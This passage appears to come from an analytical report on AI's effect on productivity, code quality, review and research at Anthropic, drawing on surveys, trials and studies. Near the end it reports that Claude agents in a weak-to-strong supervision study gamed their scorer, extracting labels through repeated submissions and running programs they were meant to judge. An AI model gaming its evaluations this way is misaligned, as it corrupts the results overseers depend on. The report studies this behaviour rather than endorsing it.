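| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 45 | 90% | 40.5 | 4.5 |

The number of lines per engineer that Anthropic did not credit to Claude rose while Claude took over most of the coding. By the third quarter, that number was 4.5 times everything an engineer merged in 2024 and more than half of the total for the second quarter of 2026.

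People can't have typed all of that. Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review code instead of typing it. Even if they still typed as much as in 2024, that would account for only 1 of the 1.6 in the second quarter and 1 of the 4.5 in the third. The rest must be code that Claude wrote without leaving a record, or files that other software generated. Anthropic gives these two reasons for calling its 80% figure conservative, and the calculation suggests that together they are substantial.

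It also suggests how far the published shares might be from the true ones. Suppose engineers typed half as much in 2026 as in 2024. That leaves 1.1 to explain in the second quarter and 4 in the third. If Claude wrote all of those lines, its true share was about 94% in the second quarter and 99% in the third. If other software generated them all, Claude's share of the code that it and people wrote was about 93% and 99%. The results are nearly the same, as long as the lines credited to Claude are its own and don't include generated files.

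These results are rough, especially for the third quarter. "More than 90%" could mean 91% or 98%. With 45 times the code, a 91% share leaves 4.1 uncredited and a 98% share leaves 0.9. A share of about 96.4% would leave 1.6, the same as in the second quarter, so uncredited lines would not have grown since June.

The two figures also cover different periods, since the 90% is for September alone and the 45 is an average over three months. If Claude's share was 80% in July, 85% in August and 90% in September, and engineers merged the same amount each month, the uncredited lines for the quarter would be 6.75 instead of 4.5.

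Finally, the multiplication works only with averages, because Claude's share is a share of the total. In the example of the ten engineers, an 80% share of the team's 8,000 lines leaves 1,600 not credited to Claude, or 160 per engineer, which is 1.6 times the 2024 level. Multiplying the median engineer's 300 lines by 20% gives 60, but the actual number for that engineer could be anywhere from 0 to 300, because Claude's share of one engineer's code can differ from its share of the team's.

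## How much more useful work gets done

Even a perfect count of Anthropic's code could not show how much more its staff get done because of AI. For that, one also needs to know how much the same people would have done without it:

Uplift = work done with AI ÷ work the same person would have done in the same time without AI

Comparing 2026 with 2024 doesn't show how much a researcher would get done now without AI. Suppose she finished three experiments a month in 2024 and finishes six now. AI has doubled her output only if she would still be finishing three without it. With two more years of practice and more computing power, she might have reached four without AI, and the uplift would then be 1.5.

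Nobody can observe what someone would have done without AI, so researchers have to estimate it. They can forbid AI on randomly chosen tasks, follow the same people from before they started using it, or ask people to imagine working without it, as Anthropic did.

### The poll of 130 research staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. They estimated how much output they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. METR (2026), which ran its own survey that spring, says Anthropic conducted the poll on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic refers readers to section 2.3.5 of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, a document reporting the model's test results and risks, for details of the method.

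Anthropic had already reported the result in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was also about four. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of 2 and 8, for example, is 4, while their ordinary average is 5. Since the median and the geometric mean agree, a few people giving very high answers can't account for the result.

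The poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI, so the fourfold figure includes the gains from earlier models. A comment on Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's previous survey, in which 16 people estimated the effect of Claude Opus 4.6. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700% more output, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. If both medians were right, Mythos Preview would have doubled output again within a few months, but 16 people are too few to support that.

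Redwood also objected that the system card didn't make clear what "productivity uplift" meant. Read literally, a fourfold uplift means that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering. It believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

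In the June report, Anthropic said it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower" than the poll's median. It still found the overall claim plausible, because a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

### Who answers, and which tasks they count

A Slack poll counts only people who choose to reply, and those who get the most from a tool may be the most likely to do so. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains. Anthropic's respondents also work for the company that makes the model. Timing may matter too, as one commenter on the Redwood post observed that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has sped up and have not yet noticed which other tasks now slow them down.

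Honest answers can also be too high, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes. Before AI, a document took her one hour and a code change took five. With AI, a code change takes one hour and a document still takes one. She used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day, and she now finishes four of each.

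| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could she do her old day's work with AI? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| How much more valuable is her day's work now? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| How much longer would her new day's work take without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 |

The middle row uses a formula that METR chose for the example, in which extra code changes add less and less value unless the number of documents also increases. An engineer who thinks "this would have taken me three days" answers 3, although her work is worth only 2.24 times as much. Without AI she would never have spent 20 hours on four code changes. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys reason this way. The wording about projects they would have worked on "regardless" should exclude whole projects that exist only because of AI, but it doesn't clearly exclude extra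 tasks within a project, such as a tenth chart or a third check of the same result.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents answered one question about how much faster AI made their tasks and several about how much more value they produced. For one of the value questions, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question.

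Even the value answers may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect of AI in an earlier METR experiment.

### METR's experiments

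In a footnote to the June report, Anthropic gives two reasons to expect the true uplift to be lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and "recent research by METR" shows that developers can overestimate their gains. METR published that result from a randomized trial in 2025 and repeated the finding in the May 2026 survey report, so Anthropic may mean either publication.

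*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

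The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their misjudgment is still relevant to a poll, but there is no obvious way to correct for it. The tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, and the developers thought they had taken about 0.8 times as long, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the poll's figure of 4 by that factor gives 2.7. METR treats the error as 40 percentage points, and subtracting that from 400% gives 3.6. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI tools, which isn't a problem at Anthropic.

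METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals both include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some refused to take part, even at $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Developers who ran several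 agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR still concluded that newer models were speeding developers up materially.

Kwa tried to infer uplift from the eightfold rise in code, without asking anyone. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with code. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, each kind of work counts according to its share of the time:

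Uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The 8 is the growth in code, and the 1 is the growth in other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. Uplift is far below eight because this other work did not grow with the code. Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work in the model, and most of the results stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Also correcting for wordier code, by the uncertain factor of 1.83 from METR's first trial, lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. But if AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

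His central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The model assumes that people divide their time in the way that most helps research. If they write extra code for other reasons, the model overestimates how much of it is useful. Even so, both his estimate and Redwood's 1.55 put the uplift at Anthropic well above one and well below the poll's four.

### What happened at another company

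*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

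Not all of that rise came from AI. To isolate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, at the level of use in April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer first took up AI, and grew as they used it more.

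The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The simplest analysis found an average gain of about 42% over all the months after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. think the stricter methods attribute too much of the rapid growth in early 2026 to general changes over time instead of to AI.

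The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting changes into smaller ones to meet the target. New features and bug fixes both rose faster than pull requests as a whole, so the extra changes were not mainly chores. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues say these checks are evidence against gaming the target but do not measure the value of the added code. At the April level of use, lines of code grew about 2.25-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests, so a line count would have shown a larger gain for the same developers.

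The company in the study resembles Anthropic in some ways. Its developers could use as much AI as they wanted, and most came to use Claude Code. He et al. regard their results as an upper bound on the industry average because conditions were so favorable. The results are not an upper bound for Anthropic, whose staff had Mythos Preview, while the newest model in the study was Opus 4.6. The gain was also much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those begun before 2022 (12%, which could have been due to chance), and Anthropic, founded in 2021, has little code that old. But the company in the study sells customer-support software, and its pull requests were mostly steps toward a product, whereas an AI researcher who chooses experiments badly can merge twice as many changes without learning more.

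For a company that sells software, a stricter test is whether the extra coding reaches users. One measure is the number of releases, the versions made available to them. A hypothetical company could double its pull requests while its releases rose by only 25%, so its measured gain would depend on which it counted.

The 25% figure would be too low if each release contained more than before. Downloads are a stricter test, but they depend partly on how many users there are and how much new software they want.

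Releases and use are reasonable measures of finished work for a product such as Claude Code, but they suit model development less well. A company may release only a few large models a year, and each needs long training runs that faster coding doesn't shorten much. Many of Anthropic's internal tools have no public releases or downloads to count.

### Work that would not otherwise have happened

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. An API is the interface one program uses to make requests of another. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. That is roughly 900 working days, or a little over a day per fix, which seems reasonable for someone tracing bugs in unfamiliar code.

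Such an estimate can make a productivity figure misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one engineer on a team of 20 spent a month overseeing the fixes while the other 19 did a normal month's work. If the fixes count as 48 months of work, the team did 19 + 48 = 67 months of work in 20 person-months, an uplift of 3.35, even though 19 of the 20 people got no more done than usual.

Before Claude, Anthropic could have assigned one engineer to these bugs for four years, or eight engineers for six months, but it didn't. The June report lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If Anthropic was choosing sensibly, the fixes were worth less than 48 months of an engineer's time. They were presumably worth at least the one month they took. If they were worth three months, the team did 22 months' worth of work in 20 months, and the uplift falls from 3.35 to 1.1.

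METR derives limits of this kind in a mathematical note on uplift. The value gained from speeding up a task is at least the time saved on the amount people used to do, and at most the time saved on the amount they do now. For work that nobody did before, the lower limit is zero. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that adds little value and that people take on only because AI has made it quick. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that a tenfold time saving on AI-assisted tasks probably doesn't mean ten times as much value.

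The fixes may still have been very valuable. Anthropic was growing fast, so it may have had no engineers to spare, and the errors may have become more harmful. The thousandfold reduction is better evidence of the fixes' value than the four-year estimate, because it describes a result rather than the work avoided. The number of errors would make it more useful, because a fall from a million failed requests a day to a thousand matters more than a fall from a thousand to one.

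### How to discount a claim about lines

An investigator with access to a company's records could estimate useful work from a claim about lines of code in four steps. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a team of ten merged 1,000 lines a day in 2024 and merges 8,000 a day in 2026.

The investigator first removes the extra lines. Experienced engineers take a sample of changes, leave out files that other software generated, and estimate how many lines the same functions would have needed in 2024. Here they reduce the 8,000 lines to 5,000.

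The team then discounts low-value work. For each change, it says whether the code would have been worth writing by hand. Half of the 5,000 lines would not have been, and the team counts each of those as a tenth of an ordinary line. That leaves the equivalent of 2,500 + 250 = 2,750 ordinary lines.

A figure per engineer per day already accounts for the time those engineers spend reviewing, so the investigator should adjust only for what it leaves out, such as lines that repair earlier mistakes and help from people outside the team. Suppose 550 of the ten-person team's 2,750 lines in 2026 are repairs, and an eleventh person, borrowed from another team, reviews code full time. The result is 2,200 ÷ 11 = 200 useful lines per person. The 2024 figure needs the same adjustment. If 100 of the 1,000 lines were repairs then, the result is 900 ÷ 10 = 90.

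Finally, the investigator compares finished products instead of line counts. The team delivered 20 features in a quarter of 2024 and 33 of similar scope in a quarter of 2026, counting only those still in use three months later. For a research team, the investigator could count completed experiments whose results changed a decision.

| Stage | 2024 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per day by the team | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |
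| After removing extra volume | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| After discounting low-value work | 1,000 | 2,750 | 2.75 |
| After subtracting repairs and outside review, per person | 90 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Finished features per quarter, per person | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The drop from 2.2 to 1.5 could mean that useful code is waiting for a design decision or a security check, or that the discounts for volume and low-value work were too small. The 1.5 also still compares two different years, so it may include gains that did not come from AI. If the team's greater experience would have raised its output to 2.4 features per person without AI, the uplift from AI is 3 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25.

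## Whether the code is good and who checks it

A line count leaves out the time people later spend fixing bad code. In the June report, Anthropic calls code good if it works and another engineer can understand and build on it. Anthropic has measurements for the first criterion, but only staff opinion for the second.

### The 76% success rate

To see whether Claude's code works, Anthropic examined records of real Claude Code sessions, grouped by whether the task was trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended. A task is open-ended if it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The other values below are approximate readings of Anthropic's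 chart from *RSI Is the New AGI*.

| Task class | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

One open-ended task began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

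A case like that is easy to judge because the jobs either crash or they don't. A new tool whose flaws show up only in use is harder to judge. A Claude judge may also accept the same wrong answer that Claude Code did. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the judge, although it checked for judge bias in a separate experiment on research decisions. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level. If the judge were always ten points too generous, the true rate would still have risen 50 points, from 16% to 66%. But the bias could grow if newer models describe their work more convincingly.

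The tasks may have changed too. Suppose that in November staff brought Claude 100 hard open-ended problems and it solved 26. In May they brought 100 equally hard ones, of which it solved 52, and 100 easier ones, all of which it solved. Its overall success rate would have risen from 26% to 76%, although its success rate on the hard problems only doubled. People may instead have given Claude harder problems as they came to trust it, in which case the overall rate would understate its improvement. Anthropic says only that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

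The measure also depends on users noticing mistakes during the session. An engineer who runs several agents at once reads less of what each one does and has fewer chances to correct it. Other faults appear only after release. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug made it keep clearing reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. Engineers then needed more than a week to find the cause. If Claude wrote that change, the judge could easily have counted the session as a success.

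### Whether other engineers can build on it

Many Anthropic employees believed that Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. Anthropic says that not all of its staff agreed, and that it expects Claude's code to be better than human code within the year. The same verdict appears in a highlighted line of the report, without the disagreement. Anthropic could test the claim by timing engineers as they modify code without knowing who wrote it, but it reports no such test.

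Even if the staff are right about the quality of each line, engineers who merge eight times as much code, with the same number of defects per line as before, would also merge eight times as many defects.

The closest independent test used AI agents as the engineers building on the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four programming benchmarks, removed the bodies of some functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the original functions' tests, so the agent and human versions did the same job. An agent then attempted a further task on each version.

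In SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the further tasks on human code and 66.7% on its own code. In SWE-bench Pro, which has longer changes across several files, the rates were 46.3% and 38.6%. It did better on its own code in another benchmark, but on only 16 tasks. Across all four models in the study, the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions in 454 cases, and 64% of those successes were on the human version. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which a reviewer could easily miss.

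This result fits the staff's view of late 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 was a current model. It doesn't show whether Mythos Preview had reached parity by the following summer, or how human engineers would have done with the same code.

Evidence from real projects is more favorable to agents, but it is older. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Developers reverted (undid) 10.5% of Claude Code's merged changes and 11.5% of people's. The study had only 267 merged changes from Claude Code, so the true odds of a revert could be anywhere from 40% lower to 36% higher than for human changes. Revert rates ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for an agent called Devin, so a finding about AI code in general may not hold for Claude's.

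Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security flaw, such as a password written into the program. At least one appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of people's. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, and a longer change has more places for such a pattern to occur. Per line, the difference was negligible. Claude Code's changes also needed about a tenth as many follow-up commits per changed line, mostly because they were nearly ten times as long.

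Revert rates don't capture problems that never become urgent. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often write a new version of logic that the codebase already contains. An engineer who later fixes a bug in one copy may overlook the other. Reviewers responded neutrally or positively to such changes, so the duplicates built up unnoticed. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that faster merging and higher acceptance rates were not consistently associated with better code after the merge. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes later reverted as output doubled at the company they followed. That is reassuring about serious failures, but not about duplicates.

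### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic's automated reviewer, which checks nearly every pull request, is a group of Claude agents that look for bugs in parallel. The agents then try to verify each suspected bug, discard false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The engineer gets a summary, along with comments on the lines in question. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25.

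Before Anthropic used this system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments. By March 2026, 54% did, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The agents found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. They once flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though some may have ignored bad comments without marking them.

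According to the June report, Anthropic also ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, before they reached production. A week after the report came out, Boris Cherny gave a much higher estimate in Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026). He described reviews by several Claude agents with different personas and said "we catch pretty much every bug".

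Both statements could be true, because they refer to different sets of bugs. Suppose engineers and agents draft code with 1,000 bugs. Existing checks catch 970, and the other 30 cause incidents. If a new reviewer catches ten of those 30, it catches a third of the bugs behind incidents, and the whole process now catches 980 of 1,000, or 98%. The retrospective test covers only bugs that had escaped every other check, which were probably harder to find than most.

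The one-third figure is still the better evidence because it comes from testing against known bugs from past incidents. Nobody can count the bugs a team hasn't discovered, and Cherny gave no count. However, Anthropic doesn't disclose how many false alarms the reviewer raised on the old changes, or whether an engineer would have acted on the warnings.

The fraction also depends on the model and the code it can access. When Anthropic ran its reviewer on the change that had made Claude forgetful, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to the other codebases involved, but Opus 4.6 did not. A newer model might therefore catch well over a third of the same incidents.

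### Why human review became the bottleneck

Claude can write code much faster than people can read it. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 took a colleague half an hour to review, eight times as much would take four hours at the same pace, and 45 times as much 22.5 hours. Reviewers also spend some of their time on code that isn't kept. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites an analysis in which 9.9% of the methods (named blocks of code) that agents wrote were deleted during review.

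Anthropic was already calling review a bottleneck in March, three months before the June report. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. It names the shared systems for storing, building and testing code as the new bottleneck.

By then, the team that makes Claude Code had reduced how much its people had to review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes the new process. Claude tests its work before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reads the work without having seen the session that produced it. After automated tests, a bug review and a security review, a classifier estimates the risk and sets the number of people who must approve the change at zero, one or two. Changes to some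 parts of the code, such as billing, always need a person's approval. Anthropic's staff use new features before customers do, and the team can switch a faulty one off quickly.

In March, Anthropic said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By October, low-risk changes to Claude Code could merge without a human approver. In June, Anthropic had predicted that once Claude's code reached parity, people would stop writing code and only review it, but on the Claude Code team, Claude was also taking over part of the reviewing.

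From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The lower share is good evidence that less human reading did not lead to a large increase in obvious failures. It is weaker evidence about overall quality, since the team sometimes fixes a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and a larger number of small, safe changes would also lower the share.

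Wang acknowledges that review also spreads knowledge of the code across the team. That knowledge is harder to maintain when agents do most of the reading. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlighted the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This is common in large software projects, but engineers usually know the parts they wrote. One employee in the June report described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

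### When the writer and the reviewer are both Claude

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs, both will miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. Two copies of Claude probably fall in between. A fresh session or a different persona can change what a model focuses on, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If Claude misunderstands how a payment system handles a timeout, it may write faulty code, write a test that expects the faulty result and then approve both.

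paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a post by a software developer, points out that Anthropic's account of its review process mentions no model other than Claude. The developer has models from other companies review code after Claude has done so. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the other model found at least one serious bug. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a timeout, and another let one user read another user's files.

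paddo calls these numbers rough. The 51 reviews include repeated passes over the same code, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. Some of the code also changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself decided which of the other models' findings were real. The post doesn't report how many of the bugs a second Claude review would have found, so it can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of another look. A separate test in the post comes closer to doing so. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four of its attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, every company's model failed, so adding a second model would not have helped there.

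## How much of the research Claude can do

Code that works and passes review can still be useless if the experiment it was written for was badly chosen or designed. Suppose a team wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Someone first has to decide that these mistakes matter more than the model's other weaknesses. Then someone has to design an experiment, such as training one small model on worked solutions and another on bare answers, and decide what difference in scores would settle the question. After that, someone writes the training code, runs it, fixes whatever crashes and records the scores. Almost all the lines of code come from this last step.

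Anthropic has tested how well Claude carries out an experiment, designs one and picks the next step in an investigation. The June report does not measure how well Claude chooses the problem to investigate.

### The code-speed test

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites part of the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Every version has to pass the same correctness checks, so a version that saves time by skipping part of the training should fail.

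Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Someone with a week might get much further than the researcher's fourfold gain, and Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked. But the difference between 4 and 52 is so large that Mythos Preview is very probably better at this exercise than a good researcher who has one working day to do it.

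The 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the program was to begin with, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. If someone had already tuned the one-hour program to run in 15 minutes, the same final version would count as a 13-fold speedup. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already tuned the code that trains Claude, because slow code wastes expensive computing time. Training a large model also requires coordinating many chips, which a small exercise may not test. Anthropic advises readers to compare models with one another and with the human researcher on the same starting code, rather than rely on the absolute number.

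That comparison is fair and shows a very large improvement in under a year, but it covers only the last step of research. Anthropic had already chosen speed as the goal, and Claude could see right away from a timer whether an idea had worked.

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, cover a wider range of work, but most of the tasks are just as well specified. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time a human expert needs. As of August 2026, the newest entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was still Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The exact values are uncertain, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate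 for Opus 4.6. The growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, tenfold increases in the horizon are not all equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen.

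### Agents that designed their own experiments

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the weak model labels pairs of chatbot answers by predicting which one people would prefer, and it is often wrong. The strong model is then trained on these labels. At worst it ends up no better than the weak model, and ideally it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

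The measure of success is how much of the gap between those two outcomes the student closes:

Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

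Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, posting their findings to a shared forum and building on one another's code. They recovered 97% after 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also had less freedom, because they were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Even so, most of the methods the researchers tuned recovered only around 20%, so the agents' 97% is a real advance on this problem, and $18,000 is a low price for it.

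It is less clear how far the advance extends beyond the original problem. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, so they could find methods that suited this test and little else. The researchers also tried the two best methods on other subjects. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

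The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective. But the method Wen and colleagues name had recovered 78% in the original experiment, so the 97% method may never have been tested on those systems. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to get a usable signal from the larger model, and say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

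In the June report, Anthropic says the agents designed every experiment themselves and that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role. That role was substantial. People deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, wrote the scoring rule, and gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered nearly three times as much as the researchers had. The agents also did worse with more detailed instructions that prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they could run a small trial first and drop an idea early.

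In this study, people still had to decide which results to trust, because some agents cheated. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. On coding problems, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was right, agents ran the program instead. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and patching the setup led to new ones. They disqualified the entries they caught.

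### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested Claude on the smaller decisions in day-to-day research. It used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher chose a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. An AI judge that could see how the session ended then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

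There were 129 such moments. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of them, and Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, in which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won about 20% of the time.

The difference between 64% and 20% comes largely from how Anthropic chose the moments. A model with exactly the same judgment as the researcher would also win more often when the researcher had chosen poorly. Suppose each makes a poor choice in 3 moments out of 10, independently of the other, and the judge splits ties evenly. When the researcher has chosen poorly, the model chooses well 70% of the time and wins, and it ties the other 30% and wins half of those, for a total of 85%. When the researcher has chosen well, the model can at best tie, and it wins 35%. So a model can win most of the moments when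 the researcher chose poorly without having better judgment overall.

The two results give a rough idea of how Claude would do across a whole session. If a tenth of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model with these scores would have the better idea about 24% of the time, rising to 42% if half were detours. It would reach 50% only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all decisions. Real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions between these extremes, and the 20% figure covers several models, so Mythos Preview may have done better. Still, the results don't suggest that it had overtaken Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the 129 moments are not a like-for-like comparison.

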